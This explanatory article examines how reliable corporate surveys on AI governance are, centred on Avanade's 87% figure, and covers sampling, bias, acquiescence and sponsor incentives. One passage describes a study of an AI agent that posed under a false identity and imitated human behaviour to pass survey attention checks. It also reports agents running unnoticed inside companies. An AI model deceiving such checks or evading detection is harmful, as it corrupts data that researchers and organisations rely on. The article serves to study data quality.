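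In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. To draw one, Vanson Bourne would have had to list every company with more than $500 million in revenue in 11 markets, then randomly pick companies and managers within them. There is no complete list of such managers, and most of those picked would probably ignore the invitation.

Research firms usually rely on opt-in panels, pools of people who signed up to answer surveys. The panel company Prodege (2025) uses a definition from ESOMAR, an international market research association, in which panel members agree to take part in future surveys if selected, generally for a reward. The definition includes rewards sites whose members also watch advertisements or download apps.

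Vanson Bourne's *VB Community*, a page about the firm's own panel, says that members undergo "several steps of verification" but doesn't explain them. In *Quantitative research*, the firm offers online or telephone surveys and promises "robust representative data".

The 3,600 respondents probably weren't a random sample, although Pogorelec doesn't name their source. The round totals of 3,600 worldwide and 1,400 in Asia-Pacific suggest quotas, where a survey firm keeps inviting people until it has enough of each kind. A random sample in which many people don't reply rarely ends on a round number. Another Vanson Bourne survey, published by the software company Unit4, also had round totals. It questioned exactly 600 people in February 2025, including 175 in the United States, 100 in the United Kingdom and 50 in France.

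Panels also have fewer suitable members than their total membership suggests. IRB (2023), which sells access to business panels, counted 242,334 members in the United States, but only 24,195 of them worked at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Its Japanese panel had 8,640 members. If a tenth of them worked at companies that large, a survey that needed 330 such people would have to persuade more than a third of those available to answer, so a research firm would probably buy from several suppliers. The trade magazine Quirk's warns that suppliers check respondents to different standards, and that everyone in the supply chain has an incentive to reach the target number of completed surveys.

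If the 3,600 had been a simple random sample, the margin of error for the 87% figure would be

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 3,600) = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points either way. With repeated random samples of this size, about 95% of the ranges calculated like this would contain the true figure. For a single market with 330 respondents, the margin would be 3.6 points.

This margin covers only chance differences between samples, not selection bias, which arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. If managers who want better control of AI were twice as likely as others to complete the survey, a result of 87% would come from a population in which only 77% wanted it. Surveying 36,000 people instead of 3,600 would shrink the margin of error to about 0.3 points but wouldn't reduce the ten-point error from selection.

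But selection would have to be extreme to overturn the result. For the true share to be 50%, managers who want better control would have to be almost seven times as likely to take part as those who don't. That is hard to believe, especially because panel invitations often don't reveal a survey's topic. So selection makes the exact figure doubtful, but it gives little reason to doubt that most such managers would give the same answer.

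Baker et al. (2010), in a report on online panels for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), concluded that opt-in panels have "inherent and significant coverage error", partly because as many as a third of American adults did not then use the internet regularly. That reason hardly applies to managers at large companies in 2026. They were also concerned that very few of the people a panel company approaches end up answering, and that concern still applies. A busy executive may be less likely to join a panel for a small reward than a middle manager with more free time.

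Official statisticians start from a list of businesses. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which includes questions about AI use, samples about 1.2 million businesses from the Bureau's register. For Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, national agencies survey roughly 150,000 of the EU's 1.5 million enterprises with ten or more employees. Many businesses don't answer these surveys either, but the agencies know the size and industry of those that don't and can adjust for them. The official results are also percentages of businesses, whereas Avanade's is a percentage of managers.

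These surveys are better for finding out how many businesses use AI. Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises used it in 2025, and 55% of those with at least 250 employees did. But the surveys don't cover whether managers think AI needs a better approval process. Anyone who wants to know that has to choose among surveys with imperfect samples, and it helps to compare how openly each publisher describes its sample.

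Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, gives a fuller description of its own survey. Its *CIM Wave 5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the sources of the 3,439 interviews: 2,947 from an online panel, 292 from river sampling (recruiting people while they are using other websites), and 200 face to face with people who have little access to the internet. It also gives a maximum margin of error of 1.67 points, the margin for a random sample of that size. Most of the interviews came from a panel, so the figure overstates the survey's precision, but readers can tell because Ofgem disclosed the sources.

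### What managers know about their AI

The figures on unsupervised AI come from managers, whose beliefs about AI can differ greatly from what their employees report. In McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace* (2025), top executives estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did. Some employees may have exaggerated, but they were reporting their own use, which the executives were guessing at.

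Reports of unapproved tools show a similar difference. In a 2025 survey reported by Deloitte, 43% of employees said they used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned, while 31% of Avanade's respondents reported unapproved tools in use. The difference is larger than it looks, because the employees spoke only for themselves and the managers presumably spoke for a whole team or company. If each person in a team of ten had a 43% chance of using such a tool, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.57¹⁰, or more than 99%, so nearly every manager should have had something to report. In practice, unapproved use is probably common at some companies and rare at others, and the two surveys covered different workforces, so the true gap is smaller than that. Still, many of Avanade's respondents probably had unapproved tools in their teams and didn't know or didn't say.

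More senior people also have gaps in their knowledge of their companies' AI. In the *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 26% of 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies said they could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems. In a survey by the research and advisory firm Gartner, about 11% of organizations were entirely unaware of what their function had spent on AI in 2025. An agent's permissions may be harder to know about than spending, which appears in a budget. For example, whether an agent can issue a refund without approval may depend on a setting that only one engineer has seen.

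Respondents' lack of knowledge could have made the 54% to 59% figures too high or too low. A manager may not know about an agent that a junior analyst set up, or may believe a supplier's claim that a product is "fully autonomous" when staff check everything it does. There is no evidence on which mistake is more common, so the existence of hidden AI does not show that the true figures are higher.

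This objection applies less to the 87% figure. A manager needs detailed knowledge to report what a system can do, but not to say that the organization needs a better way to control it. Someone who has tried and failed to find out which agents have access to payroll has good reason to agree that better control is needed.

Asking other people in the same companies would help check the decision-makers' answers. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 people, divided almost equally among leaders, managers and frontline office staff, so the three groups' answers can be compared. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) combined a survey of 20,000 workers with trillions of anonymized records of how people use the company's office software.

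Avanade ran a similar survey in August 2023, of 3,000 people who included staff and specialists as well as managers and executives. It reported that 63% of all respondents thought employees would need some new skills or entirely new ones to work with generative AI, while 41% of chief executives thought employees would need fewer skills because AI would do more of the work. If rank makes that much difference to opinions about skills, it could also affect what people report about approval and control.

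### Agreement and the form of the question

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in an experiment described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They randomly divided a sample of Americans into groups. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. The two figures add up to 117%, so if the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. When the researchers asked a third group to choose between the two causes, only 46% chose individuals.

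The agree-disagree wording therefore raised support for blaming individuals by about 14 points. Removing an effect of the same size would reduce Avanade's 87% to 73%. Acquiescence is usually weaker among people with more education, so the effect should be smaller in a survey of managers. But an item about governance offers no opposing view to choose, and saying that AI needs no better control may sound irresponsible.

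The item on control probably asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, as Gadgets Magazine's wording of another result suggests. The verb isn't conclusive, though, because Avanade's 2023 announcement used two verbs for the same result, saying first that 92% "agree" and then that 92% "believe" their organization needs to shift to an AI-first operating model. That item and the 2026 item on faster authorization both linked what companies need to staying competitive, so Avanade may have kept using the same kind of statement.

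The answers roughly fit the pattern that acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, would produce. When asked about needs, 94% agreed that governance and risk management need further development, and 87% each agreed on the need for faster authorization and better control. Where respondents apparently chose priorities, barriers or investments from a list, the figures were much lower, ranging from 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible to 47% for heavy spending on security and governance. A habit of agreeing can't raise every item on a list if people may pick only a few. But limiting their choices would lower the percentages even without acquiescence, so the difference doesn't prove that people agreed out of habit.

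Other answers suggest that respondents didn't simply agree with everything. Only 45% believed that staff use AI output without checking it, and only 32% believed that staff use AI in ways compliance would reject. If Vanson Bourne also presented these as statements to agree or disagree with, most respondents did not agree. Acquiescence also can't easily explain why 90% of respondents at the smaller companies wanted better control but only 70% at the largest did. It could have raised both figures, but it would have to be much stronger among managers at smaller companies to create the gap.

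About 60% of the respondents who did not ask for faster authorization still wanted better control. They had declined to agree with a very similar statement, so they were not agreeing automatically. For managers in general, 60% may be too low, because people who are content with the speed of approval may also have a better process. Even so, it suggests that a majority would still want better control if everyone who agrees out of habit were excluded.

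Respondents can also agree that something is needed without having to act on it. In 2023, 92% agreed that their organization needed an AI-first operating model within 12 months. Three years later, only 17% of leaders in the new survey had fundamentally redesigned their operating model around AI. The samples and wording differ, but few organizations can have done what nearly all respondents said was needed, and most of the others are presumably still in business. Respondents who say their organization "needs" something may therefore mean something closer to "would be wise to consider it".

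Executives also agree with some bold statements about AI in other companies' surveys. Aalto University's *AI Adoption and Impact Review* (2026) collects several examples. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 93% said that being able to scale AI agents within 12 months would bring a competitive advantage. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 71% said agents were advancing so fast that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would exist within two years. Few executives have the technical knowledge to make such a specific forecast, so some were probably endorsing the general idea that AI is moving quickly.

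Vanson Bourne could measure the effect cheaply by giving half of its next sample the same item and asking the other half whether their organization's current way of controlling AI is adequate or needs improvement. If 87% of the first half agreed and 85% of the second half said it needed improvement, the objection would largely disappear.

### Careless, false and AI-generated answers

Some people answer surveys without reading them, and some lie about who they are. Business surveys attract these people because they tend to pay more than consumer surveys. A student can claim to run technology at a bank, and learn from a rejected attempt which job titles qualify. In Avanade's 2023 survey, respondents reported their own rank and their company's revenue, and the researchers didn't ask for the company's name. This let respondents be candid but made their claims hard to check.

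Bots, programs that fill in forms automatically, made the problem worse. Monash Lens' *Digital deception* (2025) explains that bots can complete many surveys at once and so distort the results. Impossible speed or nonsense in the text boxes often exposed older bots, but language models have made these signs much less reliable.

*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), a paper in PNAS by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an AI agent he built to take surveys under an invented identity. The agent gave answers consistent with that identity, spent a plausible time reading, moved the mouse and typed with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, and cost about five cents per survey. A fraudster paid a dollar for each completed survey could make a good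 profit with such a tool. The experiment doesn't show how many answers in commercial panels come from AI.

Estimates of how many survey answers are AI-generated vary a great deal between real samples. The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* describes a study of answers about hydrogen energy from a managed panel and from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Human coders judged 7.5% of the MTurk answers to be probably AI-generated, compared with 0.8% of the panel's. Many of the suspicious answers had passed attention checks and other standard controls. The coders could flag only text that looked artificial, so they may have missed better imitations. Because the two sources differed so much, it matters where Vanson Bourne found its respondents.

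False answers would have to be very common to change the 87% much. If 7.5% of the responses were false and every one of them agreed with the item, 86% of genuine respondents would still have agreed. If 20% were false, 84% would have. If the false responses were random instead, only about half of them would agree, so the published figure would be too low.

The five figures on unsupervised AI are easier to doubt, because they are closer together than one would expect for such different technologies. Careless respondents often give the same answer to every question in a grid, which researchers call straight-lining. Avanade could check for this by counting how many people gave identical answers for all five kinds of AI. Some would have had good reasons, but if the number were very large, the differences among the five percentages would come from the few people whose answers varied.

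Survey firms also use AI to catch bad answers. AAPOR's *Leveraging AI to improve data quality* describes QualityScore, a commercial system that uses more than 175 pieces of information about each respondent, including answering speed, repeated identical answers, pasted text and mouse movements. *Is panel fraud the new ad fraud*, by the research company Kantar, reports that Kantar screens written answers for ChatGPT text and has added facial verification for people trying to join its best panels. Shakespeare (2026), in *Reality Report*, argues for firms running their own panels. YouGov, the polling company Shakespeare co-founded, has done this since 2000.

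None of these methods is complete. Westwood's agent imitated the mouse movements and reading times that some systems examine. Facial verification can confirm that a real person joined the panel, but not that the person is a manager at a company with $500 million in revenue. Quirk's recommends telephone or video interviews for business surveys, because a researcher can question someone who claims to be an expert. Interviewing 3,600 managers in 11 markets this way would take much longer and cost much more.

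### Avanade's interest in the results

Avanade uses its research to find customers for its AI services. Its *Winning with AI research report* asks readers to register for an earlier report and describe their "challenge or need" so that Avanade can connect them with one of its experts. When Avanade published a survey of mid-sized companies in 2025, Computer Weekly's *Avanade* treated the obstacles respondents named as a guide to where technology resellers could help.

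*Voice of the market research industry* (2021), published by the public relations agency Red Lorry Yellow Lorry, is an interview with John Mackay, Vanson Bourne's head of marketing. Mackay recommended planning a "family of content" around a survey, because the results can be re-ordered to tell different stories to different audiences. He also gave sensible advice about method: he suggested comparing senior managers with junior staff, and warned clients against stoking fear unnecessarily.

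A sponsor influences the questions and also chooses how to present the results. In 2023, Avanade announced that 49% of employees "admit they do not have the utmost confidence" in their organization's risk management for generative AI. About half therefore did have the utmost confidence, which is a high level of trust. Both descriptions are accurate, but the one Avanade chose is more likely to persuade readers to hire a consultancy like Avanade.

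Avanade's interest in the results doesn't make the answers false. Vanson Bourne sells its services partly on its reputation for credible research, and inventing data would put that at risk. Avanade wants clients to rebuild their business around AI, yet some of the published results are awkward for it. Of those who moved fast, 46% had security, privacy or compliance problems, and only 26% of respondents gave top priority to the fastest possible deployment. A fair reader would trust the answers more than the headlines and look closely at what the survey didn't ask. For instance, none of the published results gives the share of managers who are satisfied with their present controls.

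### What Avanade would need to disclose

ESOMAR's guideline on online sample quality covers both the companies that commission surveys and those that supply respondents. AAPOR's code of ethics is more specific about what readers should be able to find out. The table compares the code's main items with the information in Pogorelec's article.

| AAPOR's code asks for | Pogorelec's article gives |
|---|---|
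| Who paid for the survey and who ran it | Vanson Bourne ran it; Avanade's role is only implied |
| Exact questions and answer options | Paraphrases |
| The population the survey covers | Decision-makers at companies above $500 million in revenue, in three regions |
| How the researchers found and selected respondents | Nothing |
| Whether people answered online or by telephone, and when | Nothing |
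| Sample size and a discussion of precision | 3,600 in total; no group sizes or discussion of precision |
| How the researchers weighted the results | Nothing |
| How they checked the quality of the data | Nothing |

A news article has limited space, so Avanade is responsible for providing these details. In its 2023 announcement, the company met part of the standard by naming the research firm, month, countries, industries and ranks, and by stating that respondents had reported their own eligibility. It did not explain how the firm had found them or how many people had declined to take part.

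The most useful document Avanade could publish about the 2026 survey would be the questionnaire, with the number of people who chose each answer. It would show whether the 87% agreed strongly or only somewhat, whether they could answer "don't know", and whether the 54% to 59% include teams that don't use the technology. The next most useful would be a breakdown of respondents by source, with the number of people invited from each and the number of responses Vanson Bourne rejected. Vanson Bourne needs most of this information to run and analyse a survey, so publishing it would take Avanade little extra work.

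## What other surveys of company AI controls found

Avanade's questionnaire is not public, so one practical way to check its results is to compare them with surveys that asked different people different questions. At least a dozen surveys in 2026 covered some part of AI governance, and their headline figures seem to conflict mostly because their questions differed. For example, the November survey described in EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* (2026) seems to contradict Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026), which reported in July that 96% of finance chiefs were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance framework.

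### Written policies

Nearly all very large American companies have an AI policy, but many of these policies are out of date. In EY's September survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies, 98% said they had a formal policy, according to Neely. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) adds that 91% of the organizations used AI agents, and that 49% of those users, or about 90 of the 202, had not tailored their governance framework to agents.

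Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports a much lower figure because it measured more than whether a company had a document. Of 3,235 leaders at companies already using AI, 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Elsewhere, Deloitte lists what the other companies lacked, such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record every step an agent takes.

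Deloitte ran the survey in August and September 2025, when only 23% of the companies used agents to even a moderate extent. Many of the 79% without mature governance therefore had few agents or none, and these companies made up at least 56% of the whole sample. The companies to worry about, those that used agents at least moderately without mature governance, could be anywhere from 2% to 23% of the sample, depending on how many of the 21% with mature governance were also among the 23%.

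Boards have often approved spending on AI without deciding how to govern it. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports on a survey of 950 senior leaders by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton. The survey found that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments and 48% had not set expectations for AI governance, so at least 23% had approved investments without setting expectations. Companies in this group may still have an AI policy, since a legal department can write one that the board never discusses.

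### Whether the controls work

In December, EY (2026) released its first Trust in Agentic AI survey, which it ran with the research firm Oxford Economics among 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EY, 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. At least 35% therefore let agents make or approve such decisions without having all three capabilities across most of their agents.

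The 6% figure is so low partly because an organization had to have every capability to be counted. Individual capabilities were far more common. EconoTimes reports that 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all agents. If 39% of organizations had each of three capabilities, and having one didn't affect the chance of having another, only 0.39³, or about 6%, would have all three. In practice, organizations with one capability are probably more likely to have the others, but few organizations can still meet a definition that requires several fairly common capabilities at once.

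In EY's survey, 99% of organizations reported at least one AI agent problem or near miss in the previous year that required someone to step in. EY did not assess severity, so the 99% could include minor errors, such as booking the wrong meeting room, as well as serious ones, such as paying the wrong supplier.

The 6% did report better results. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. The true difference may be larger, because an organization with poor monitoring may not know about the errors it failed to stop. But 6% of 1,754 is only about 105 respondents, and not all of them had an incorrect action to report. Well-run organizations may also have both better controls and fewer failures.

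Organizations with the full set were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, by 54% to 33%. Avanade's figures on unsupervised AI may therefore include managers who report that their team's AI acts alone because their company has unusually good controls.

EY's finding that 65% could halt an agent immediately can be reconciled with Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), in which most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits. An engineer can withdraw one agent's access in a minute, but to pause AI across a company that has overspent, someone has to notice the bill, find out which teams ran it up and persuade their managers to stop. Deloitte's result suggests that most companies would be slow to stop an agent that was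 wasting money, but it doesn't show that they would take days to stop one that was deleting customer records.

Respondents' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can see what their AI is doing. The Paypers describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% were confident that they could monitor AI agents and 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. At least half must have been in both groups. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because finding an unknown agent shows that someone was looking, but it also shows that the agent had been running unnoticed. Only 21% of organizations had a formal process for retiring agents, so some of the unknown agents may have been old projects that nobody switched off.

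Osterman Research found a similar pattern among 750 leaders responsible for data, security or AI. More than four in five organizations were confident that they could prevent unauthorized access to data through AI, yet up to 72% of those had experienced such an incident in the past year. Questions about events are therefore more useful than questions about confidence, although people can also forget or conceal events. Neely notes that 36% of respondents to EY's US survey reported an AI incident with material negative effects. That is a much stricter criterion than the "problem or near miss" that 99% reported in December.

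### How widely companies use agents, and what slows them down

Estimates of how many companies use agents depend on what counts as use. EY's 91% includes companies only running pilots, while McKinsey's 40% for large organizations covers only those scaling agents. Even in those organizations, agents may be concentrated in a few departments. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 31% of larger enterprises were scaling coding agents.

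Between April and June, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48% said agents can start and complete tasks that span workflows, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action driven by AI. These executives run AI programs, so they experience the delays directly, but the 75% figure fits the response to another question in Avanade's survey, in which most respondents said AI initiatives need faster authorization.

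*AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers in EY's US survey knew their organization had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Since 98% had a formal policy, at least 45% had a policy and knew their organization had bypassed its processes.

Bypassing a review can leave problems undetected. Among organizations in the same survey that put AI deployments through formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the findings changed decisions about deployment. Neely considers this the survey's most useful result.

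The survey with the 96% gap figure came from HFS Research and Rackspace, which runs computing and AI systems for others. They questioned 502 senior AI decision-makers in August and September 2026, all at companies with at least $100 million in revenue and at least an AI pilot under way. According to EconoTimes, 78% saw governance failures as a bigger barrier to expanding AI than technical failures. The most common shortcoming, which 55% reported, was in overseeing autonomous AI after deployment.

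| Date (2026) | Sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Deloitte | 3,235 leaders at companies using AI | Mature governance of agents | 21% have it |
| April | Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders | Board expectations for AI governance | 48% of boards have set none |
| July | Deloitte | Finance chiefs | Confidence in AI governance framework | 96% somewhat or very confident |
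| August | McKinsey | Respondents at organizations above $1 billion in revenue | Scaling of AI agents | 40% are scaling them |
| September | EY | 202 AI decision-makers at large US public companies | Formal AI policy | 98% have one |
| | | | Detection of unauthorized agents | 26% cannot do it |
| | | | Bypassing governance to deploy faster | 47% know of it |
| Third quarter | Deloitte | North American finance chiefs | Time to pause AI that exceeds cost limits | Several business days or longer at most organizations |
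| November | IBM and Oxford Economics | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | Agents that complete tasks across workflows | 48% have them |
| | | | Delays from governance, risk or compliance | 75% report them |
| November | HFS Research and Rackspace | 502 AI decision-makers | Significant governance gaps | 96% report them |
| November | Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at companies above $500 million in revenue | Need for a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% agree |
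| December | EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents that make or approve material decisions | 41% allow it |
| | | | Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% have all three |

### Why the gap figures run from 26% to 96%

Broad questions about need get high agreement because people with almost any dissatisfaction will say yes. Avanade's 87% is one example. Another is an IBM result, reported by EconoTimes, in which 77% of technology executives said AI adoption had outpaced governance. Results vary more when the question is about a specific capability, because companies differ in what they can do. In EY's two surveys, 26% could not detect unauthorized agents, and 35% did not report being able to halt an agent immediately.

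A single word can account for most of the difference between these figures. Dataconomy reports on a survey of 235 senior security leaders by Cybersecurity Insiders and the software company Saviynt, in which 92% of organizations lacked *full* visibility into their AI identities, the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. A company with 400 such accounts and one missing from its register would count among the 92%. It could also truthfully tell EY that it can detect unauthorized agents, so the 92% and the 26% could both be true of the same companies.

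Asking whether a company has any gap pushes the percentage up, while asking whether it has every control pushes it down. EconoTimes refers to the "most frequently cited shortcoming" in the HFS survey, which suggests that respondents chose from a list and that anyone who picked at least one item counted towards the 96%. Suppose the list had six unrelated problems, each affecting 42% of companies. Then 96% of companies (1 − 0.58⁶) would have at least one, even though each problem affected only a minority. The other 4%, the companies with no significant gap, are close to the 6% in EY's December survey that had the full set of controls, so the two surveys' results are more alike than they look.

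Survey findings also depend on where a sponsor draws the line on a scale. PPC Land describes a survey in which 15% of organizations had no formal AI governance and another 30% let individual business units define it as they went along. According to the report, 85% could not verify that their controls were consistently applied, a figure apparently reached by counting everyone who did not choose the best answer. A sponsor could therefore use the same responses to report a gap of 15%, 45% or 85%. In Deloitte's survey, 30% of respondents rated their company highly prepared for AI in risk and governance, and 42% rated it moderately prepared. A headline writer could report either that 70% are not highly prepared or that 72% are at least moderately prepared.

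Deloitte's 96% includes finance chiefs who were only somewhat confident in their company's framework as well as those who were very confident. Someone who is somewhat confident could easily agree in Avanade's survey that the company needs a better framework. The respondents' jobs probably matter too. In the Saviynt survey, 95% of security leaders doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI agents. Security leaders routinely look for ways controls can fail, while a finance chief may know the framework mainly from board papers.

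EY (2025) reported in June that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. EY (2025) then surveyed 975 executives in August and September and found that the average organization had introduced seven of the nine responsible AI measures on EY's list. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that companies improved in between. If a third of organizations had all nine measures and the rest had six, the average would be seven, but a survey that counted only organizations with all nine would still report a third.

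Answers to questions about speed depend just as much on wording. In March, EY (2026) reported that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive AI vetting, whereas only 26% of Avanade's respondents made deploying AI as quickly as possible one of their highest priorities. Technology companies may be in more of a hurry than banks or hospitals. But each sponsor also made the alternative to its headline answer sound unreasonable, since few people want *exhaustive* vetting of anything or want to admit that they are going as fast as they can.

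The same EY poll found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives lacked formal approval or oversight. This is a share of initiatives, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of companies. A company with 100 initiatives could have 52 that lack formal approval or oversight and still oversee all of its most dangerous systems.

### Results that hold up across surveys

Few organizations rate their own AI governance at the top level, however the survey question defines that level. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 68% called their governance reactive or still developing, while 7% said it had reached advanced maturity, with policies that software enforces in real time. The table lists this result with similar ones, including one from Creatio's survey and one that O'Bannon reported.

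| Survey | Most favorable description | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY and Oxford Economics | Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Advanced maturity with real-time enforcement | 7% |
| Survey in PPC Land | Controls that the organization can verify | 15% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt | Effective governance of AI access to core systems | 16% |
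| Deloitte | Mature governance of agents | 21% |
| O'Bannon | Governance fully aligned with the pace of implementation | 26% |
| Creatio | Fully established AI governance | 29% |

The share with mature controls depends on how maturity is defined, but it stays below a third in samples of security chiefs, AI executives and general managers. This supports Avanade's broad finding that most managers see room for improvement. It is much weaker evidence of how many companies have dangerously weak controls, because "not yet mature" covers both companies with no rules and companies that review their logs each morning rather than continuously.

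Unclear responsibility is the specific problem with the most consistent results across the surveys. In Avanade's survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. In IBM's, 61% said rights to make decisions about AI were clearly set out and applied consistently, and 39% did not. The survey in PPC Land found that 29% had no single owner for AI-related risk. The three questions differed, yet the results are within ten points of one another. A tendency to agree with survey statements can't easily explain this, because it would raise Avanade's 37% and lower IBM's 39%.

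IBM's survey also found that 73% had identified which decisions require human oversight, but only 61% had decision rights that people applied consistently. This suggests that listing the decisions is easier than getting every department to follow the list.

The surveys also found that AI often acts without a person, though EY's results show that this is less common when the stakes are higher. EconoTimes reports that 85% of the agent users in EY's US survey had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement. In the December survey, 83% of respondents used agents for lower-risk internal work and 60% for tasks involving customers. The share fell to 41% for material business decisions, 21% for initiating financial transactions and 19% for signing and executing contracts. Avanade's figures of 54% to 59% for AI that can act unsupervised are plausible given these results, which suggest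 that much of the unsupervised work is routine.

Written policies are also much more common than working controls. In EY's US survey, the same 202 people answered questions about both, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. At least 24% of them had a formal policy but no way to detect an unauthorized agent breaking it.

Agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if their sponsors had no common interest, because a shared incentive can produce a shared bias. EY, Deloitte, McKinsey, Grant Thornton and Avanade sell advice, IBM and Saviynt sell software, and Rackspace runs AI systems for clients. Nearly all of them can earn money from a company that decides its AI controls are inadequate. The HFS survey included a question about buying help with governance, and 73% said they would pay more than basic infrastructure costs for a managed service that included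 accountability for it. Results on specific points, such as whether somebody can switch off an agent, deserve more trust than the broad ones because it is harder to write leading questions about them.

### Avanade's own earlier surveys

Avanade also surveyed companies about AI in 2023, when 49% of respondents lacked the utmost confidence in their organization's management of generative AI risk. In 2026, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The 38-point difference doesn't measure a rise in concern, because someone who had the utmost confidence in 2023 could still have wanted better controls.

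The respondents also changed. The 2023 survey included ordinary staff, Avanade's next large survey covered only the mid-market, and the 2026 survey added companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. At the 2026 rates of agreement, a sample of only mid-market companies would have given 90% instead of 87%, so adding the larger companies could produce a three-point fall between surveys even if nobody had changed their mind.

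The subject has also changed, from chatbots to agents that can act. A European bank's head of AI strategy told Deloitte that companies had prepared, "but for a different future." Avanade's earlier finding that 48% of organizations had complete guidelines for responsible AI is a poor baseline too, because some of those guidelines presumably don't cover agents.

Deloitte offers a better trend because it repeated a question about preparedness. The share of respondents who called their organization highly prepared in risk and governance rose from 24% to 30% in a year. Over a different year, the share of McKinsey's large-company respondents who were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%. The two surveys have different samples, and "highly prepared" is a matter of opinion. But together they suggest how managers could truthfully report both that their controls had improved and that they needed better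 ones more than before.
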